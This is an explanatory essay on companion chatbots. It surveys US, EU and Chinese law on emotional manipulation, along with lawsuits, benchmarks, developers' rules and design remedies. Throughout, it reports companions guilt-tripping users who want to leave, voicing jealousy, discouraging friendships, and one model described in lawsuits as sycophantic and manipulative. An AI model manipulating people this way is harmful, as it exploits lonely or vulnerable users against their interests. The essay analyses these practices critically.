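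If a man tells his companion that he won't visit his mother, agreeing is the easiest reply, and he would probably like it. Agreeing could also suit the company, since a man who sees less of his family may spend more time on the app, so an objection is unlikely to be a trick to keep him there. But telling him "A good son would go" would impose one view of family duty on him, and it could harm him if his mother has been abusive.

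The companion could say that his mother may be hurt if she hears nothing, and ask whether he would prefer to go for an hour, send a message or stay away completely. This gives him a reason he can weigh against things the companion doesn't know. If he answers that she used to hit him, the companion should drop the objection. If he just says he has decided, it should accept that too, and be as friendly the next evening as it was before.

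The last condition is the hardest to meet, because he may feel penalised even if the companion does everything right. Someone with nobody else to talk to could hear a mild question as a threat to the relationship, and go to the party only to keep the companion's approval. The companion could tell him that its friendliness doesn't depend on what he decides, but that would help only if he believed it. He is more likely to believe it if the companion has disagreed with him before and stayed friendly than if it has agreed with everything for a year.

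## Laws and design rules for companion AI

In the United States, laws about AI companions usually don't prohibit a companion from making an adult feel guilty for going to bed. State laws mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to respond to signs of suicide risk. The direct limits on companions' use of guilt and jealousy protect only minors. The European Union (EU) bans manipulative AI for users of all ages, but only when it is likely to cause significant harm. China goes further, with rules against emotional manipulation and delaying users who want to leave.

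### American state laws

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A company must tell users that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The company must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must give them a break reminder at least every three hours and some protection from sexual content.

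SB 243 doesn't limit how a companion responds when a user says goodbye or mentions a boyfriend. An earlier version, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The final law doesn't include this requirement, which might have restrained some cliffhangers but wouldn't have stopped guilt trips. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only over duties in the final law.

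New York's law, in force since November 2025, leaves the same gap. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion without a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis line. Companies must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human and repeat the notice every three hours in a continuing conversation, according to a summary by the law firm Fenwick, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to another law firm's summary, Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

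Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), much more directly addresses the behaviour that researchers have found on companion apps. From 1 January 2027, companies must take measures to stop companions from manipulating minors into longer conversations. The law's list of manipulative techniques includes "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment" when a user wants to stop chatting, use the app less or delete their account. It also lists excessive praise, messages designed to isolate the user from friends or family, and claims that the relationship depends on a gift or purchase.

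These rules apply only to users under eighteen. For adults, Connecticut requires the crisis procedure and a notice every three hours if the user could mistake the companion for a person. It also bars the companion from claiming to be human, but the companion can still tell an adult "I'm lonely without you."

Even for minors, the ban applies only if the company knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18, and the technique must be "intended to extend interaction". A company whose model picked up pleading from romantic fiction might argue that nobody intended the pleading to do this. Another clause makes this defence harder by forbidding companies to optimise engagement in ways that disregard the protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the law doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence", which companies are forbidden to foster in minors.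 Only the attorney general can enforce these rules.

Oregon and Washington laws take effect on the same day and also restrict simulated abandonment only for minors, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Follow-up bills in California and New York also focus on minors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a bill about sexual content, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors.

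Adults might still benefit indirectly from rules for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that companies may give everyone the hourly notices that Connecticut requires for minors, because one standard is simpler to run than two. A company that is unsure of its users' ages might also remove guilt trips for everyone. But a company with good age checks could keep guilt trips for adults.

### The European ban on manipulation

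The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Guidelines from the European Commission, which aren't binding, divide the ban into four conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
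3. These techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden or intentional. Under the guidelines, it can be open, because the ban also protects people who notice the influence but can't control or resist it. It can also be unintentional, so the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data. A company therefore couldn't defend a companion that pleads with users just by showing that nobody wrote the plea. It would have a better defence if the effect was incidental and the company had taken proper steps to prevent it.

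The fourth condition is the main obstacle. Jessie's needy plea kept people an average of 26 seconds longer, which is far from significant harm. Regulators can consider cumulative effects and the user's vulnerability, so they would have a stronger case if a companion had spent a year discouraging a lonely man from seeing his friends. But they would also need to show a plausible causal link between the companion's messages and his decline, and such links have been hard to establish in long-term studies.

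The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and partly subjective. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Loneliness and grief aren't listed, so a case about a bereaved user would usually have to rely on the general ban. The forum also explains that a system can lawfully appeal to emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. This would help the user's case, because a companion that claims to need someone probably isn't giving accurate information.

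Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the Act sets the maximum at the lower figure, so an app with the average revenue of about $356,000 would risk at most about $25,000. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe.

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure duty doesn't limit what the chatbot says afterwards.

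A law that the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 could reach further. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would ban businesses from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, even if they cause no significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It could also add designs to a blacklist without new legislation, which would be useful if companies replaced guilt trips with another tactic. The proposal's test of vulnerability includes a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement, which could plausibly cover a recent bereavement.

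It is unclear whether a companion's messages count as part of an "interface", a word that suggests buttons and menus. A plea that appears when someone tries to cancel a subscription would fit more easily than a jealous remark in ordinary conversation. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new prohibitions on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, but argues that the proposal still leaves too much for users to do. The European Parliament and the member states haven't yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the final law came into force.

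### China's rules for users of all ages

China's measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. Article 8 bans catering to users so much that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer. It also bans using emotional manipulation to get them to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Article 19 requires companies to give users a convenient way to leave and to stop the service promptly when a user asks to go, without prolonging the conversation.

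Of these laws, Article 19 comes closest to banning the farewell tactics for adults. It would cover a promise of one more thing as well as a guilt trip, because it applies whichever emotion the companion uses. A companion's jealousy about a user's boyfriend could fall under Article 8 if it damaged the couple's relationship, though a single jealous remark probably wouldn't.

The fines are small. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, it can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to twice that if someone's life or health suffers. Regulators can also order the company to stop the service, which is a much bigger threat. Companies must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. However, Just Security notes that the assessment has no separate category for emotional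 dependence.

The largest companies responded by removing companions altogether. Doubao and Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026, shut down their user-made characters around the deadline, with about ten days' notice. Some users had modelled characters on relatives who had died, and others lost a companion they had regarded as a lover for two years. The rule didn't require this, but its wording was vague enough that removing the characters was the safest way to comply.

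ByteDance, the company behind Doubao, sent those users to its companion app Maoxiang, where one of Chen and Hiniker's participants had encountered a jealous professor character. Smaller apps also kept running. A strict rule could therefore move people from a cautious company's product to a less cautious company's product.

The table applies each law to two cases. In the first, an adult says goodnight and the companion replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" In the second, the companion objects to an adult user's boyfriend. No court has ruled on either case, so the verdicts are an interpretation.

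| Law | Status in December 2026 | Plea at bedtime | Jealousy about a boyfriend |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York companion law | In force | Allowed | Allowed |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Companion rules start in January 2027 | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU ban on manipulation | In force | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
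| EU disclosure duty | In force | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Possibly banned | Less likely to be banned |
| China's measures | In force | Banned if it delays leaving | Banned if it damages the relationship |

### Why disclosure does little

The people who answered Jessie politely all knew that she was an AI, but disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people give in to a companion because they have mistaken it for a person. California requires a notice only when a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion is human, so it wouldn't require one for such users.

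The earlier model of compliance shows the difference between a notice and a limit on pressure. In its invented example, staying up cost a user 2 units, and the companion complained 60% of the time with a sting of 8. A notice can reduce only the sting. To get the user to bed, it would have to bring the sting below

2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.3,

a fall of nearly 60%. Telling people that their partner was an AI did make them feel less close in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has shown an effect of that size on guilt. If the companion stopped complaining, the user would go to bed however much a complaint would have hurt.

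Disclosure still helps people who believe more about a companion than the facts support, such as the Replika users who thought theirs might be sentient. Connecticut's rule that a companion can't contradict the disclosure notice helps them more than the notice itself. But the rule covers only claims to be human, so a companion could still answer "I might be" when asked whether it is sentient.

A more useful notice would tell users something they don't already know. A company could disclose that it earns more when users stay subscribed, that it chooses replies that keep people talking longer, or that it instructs a character to act jealous. Someone who had read Ani's system prompt might take her outbursts less personally, but might still find them just as unpleasant.

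### Regulators and lawsuits

Regulators have mostly acted on privacy and the safety of children. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million after finding that it had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. The fine didn't concern Replika's claims to be lonely.

In January 2025, three advocacy groups, including Encode and the Young People's Alliance, alleged in a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Luka had marketed Replika deceptively and designed it to make people emotionally dependent. That September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companions and limit harm to children and teenagers. Just Security reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

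The FTC can already act against deceptive or unfair practices, whatever the customer's age. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A companion's message "I'm lonely without you" might not be deceptive if users know that software wrote it. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A company would probably reply that anyone can avoid such messages by closing the app, so the FTC would need evidence that dependent users find this hard.

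Several families have sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides or other harm. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle a group of these cases, including one by the mother of the Florida teenager whose companion had asked him to "come home". Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the allegations in those cases were true. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that it had endangered children. Because the company is now bankrupt, a state that won such a case might recover little money.

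In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. A judgment in a case like this could show whether ordinary product liability law protects adults from emotional pressure without a new law on companion AI. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

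### Free speech and adult choice

A law against guilt trips would regulate what a chatbot says, so in the United States it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that games deserve the same protection as books and films. Role-play with a jealous fictional character has a lot in common with books and films. Courts have also blocked social media laws similar to some proposals for companions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the examples of Virginia's default limit of an hour a day for minors and Colorado's required warnings.

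Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 the judge in the Florida case refused to dismiss it and said she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The case settled before a higher court could rule. Even if the output is speech, a company whose chatbot falsely claims distress to keep a paying customer is in a weaker legal position than a novelist who writes a clingy character.

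The other objection is that adults should be free to choose a companion that other people consider bad for them. Just Security, which favours stronger American rules, concedes that a companion can be a harmless comfort to one person and a dependency for another. The Chinese shutdowns show that companies may withdraw companions when they have to guess what the rules allow, and the people who lost one included adults who had done nothing wrong.

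A narrower rule would answer much of both objections. It could require companions to let users leave when they ask, and not to falsely claim to need them unless the user has chosen a character who does so. This would be harder to call censorship, since the user decides what the character may say. But courts might still object to the government setting the default, and some users would choose a jealous character without realising how it would affect them later.

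### Testing how models respond to attachment

INTIMA, a set of tests by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, shows how outsiders can measure companion-like behaviour. It contains 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours in four categories. The researchers classify each reply as reinforcing companionship (for example, by claiming feelings), maintaining a boundary (for example, by encouraging the user to talk to friends) or neutral.

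In a test of four general-purpose models (Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4), all of them gave replies that reinforced companionship much more often than other kinds of reply. The models differed in which sensitive subjects they handled carefully.

A model can score poorly on INTIMA without making users feel guilty. For example, a warm reply to a grateful user counts as reinforcing companionship, though it may do no harm. The prompts also contain no shared history that a companion could complain about.

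The test set EUDAIMONIA is more useful for this purpose because it scores guilt language separately. But neither would reliably catch the ChatGPT companion's reply about whether its user would stop talking to it if his life got better, because the reply contained no insult, threat or request to stay. A better test would continue a conversation for weeks, have the user mention friends and other plans, and record whether the companion discourages those friendships or plans.

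### Developers' own rules

Some developers' written rules protect adults more than American law does. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under the new guidance, a model should respect people's real-world ties and avoid language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on it. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the around 800 million at the time, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

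Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude can give emotional support to people who rely on it, but should care whether they have other good sources of support. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. The constitution also prohibits psychologically manipulating users against their interests, and businesses that build products on Claude can't switch this protection off. If a companion app's system prompt told Claude to make users feel guilty for leaving, Claude should refuse.

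These rules would cover both the bedtime plea and the jealous boyfriend, for users of any age. But they are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. A written rule also doesn't guarantee how a model will behave, as shown by Theodore, a customised version of Claude that described itself as "possessive". And a companion company that dislikes the rules can use a different model, including one it can download and retrain.

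### Design measures

The easiest remedy to build is a plain goodbye. When a user says they are leaving, the companion wishes them well without asking a question, complaining or holding anything back for later. The wellbeing app Flourish shows that this is possible. A plain goodbye would stop a companion from making users feel guilty when they leave for bed, but not from sending a notification the next morning saying it feels hurt, or sulking when the user mentions a date.

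A rule against claims of need would cover those cases too. The companion couldn't say it was lonely, jealous or afraid of deletion unless the user had asked for such a character. But it could still enforce a norm without claiming a need, for example by saying "A good girlfriend would tell me where she is." Companies would therefore also have to restrict reproaches about the user's time and relationships.

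Usage limits are poorly suited to preventing manipulation, because a companion can guilt-trip a user in a few seconds. *Measuring Machine Companionship* reports average use of 5.5 hours a week, or about 47 minutes a day, so a typical user would probably never see a reminder that appears after two or three hours of continuous use. Reminders may help the heaviest users, but a strict cut-off could hurt someone who has nobody else to talk to late at night.

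Independent audits could check whether the other measures work, but they have to be large enough. If a companion made a guilt-inducing remark at 1% of goodbyes, an auditor would need about 300 goodbyes for a 95% chance of seeing even one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Auditors should also use accounts with months of history, because a new account may never trigger messages complaining of neglect. Ideally they would see what the company rewards when it trains the model or selects replies, and how users behave afterwards. They could then publish ratings, as crash-test programmes do for cars, so people could compare companions before becoming attached to one.

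Advance notice of changes protects users from a different kind of pressure, the fear that a companion may turn cold without warning. China requires companies to announce in advance when a service is closing, according to Latham & Watkins. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required companies that sell paid AI subscriptions to disclose whether they can reduce what the product does, and to mention new or modified limits at renewal. Neither rule clearly covers an update that keeps every feature but changes the companion's personality.

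Doubao and Qwen users got ten days, which isn't long to say goodbye to a character modelled on a dead parent. A company could give several weeks' notice, explain what will change and why, and let people save their conversations. It could also keep the old version available for a while, unless it was dangerous. The company should announce the change itself, because a companion that announced its own replacement could easily sound like it was begging the user to save it.
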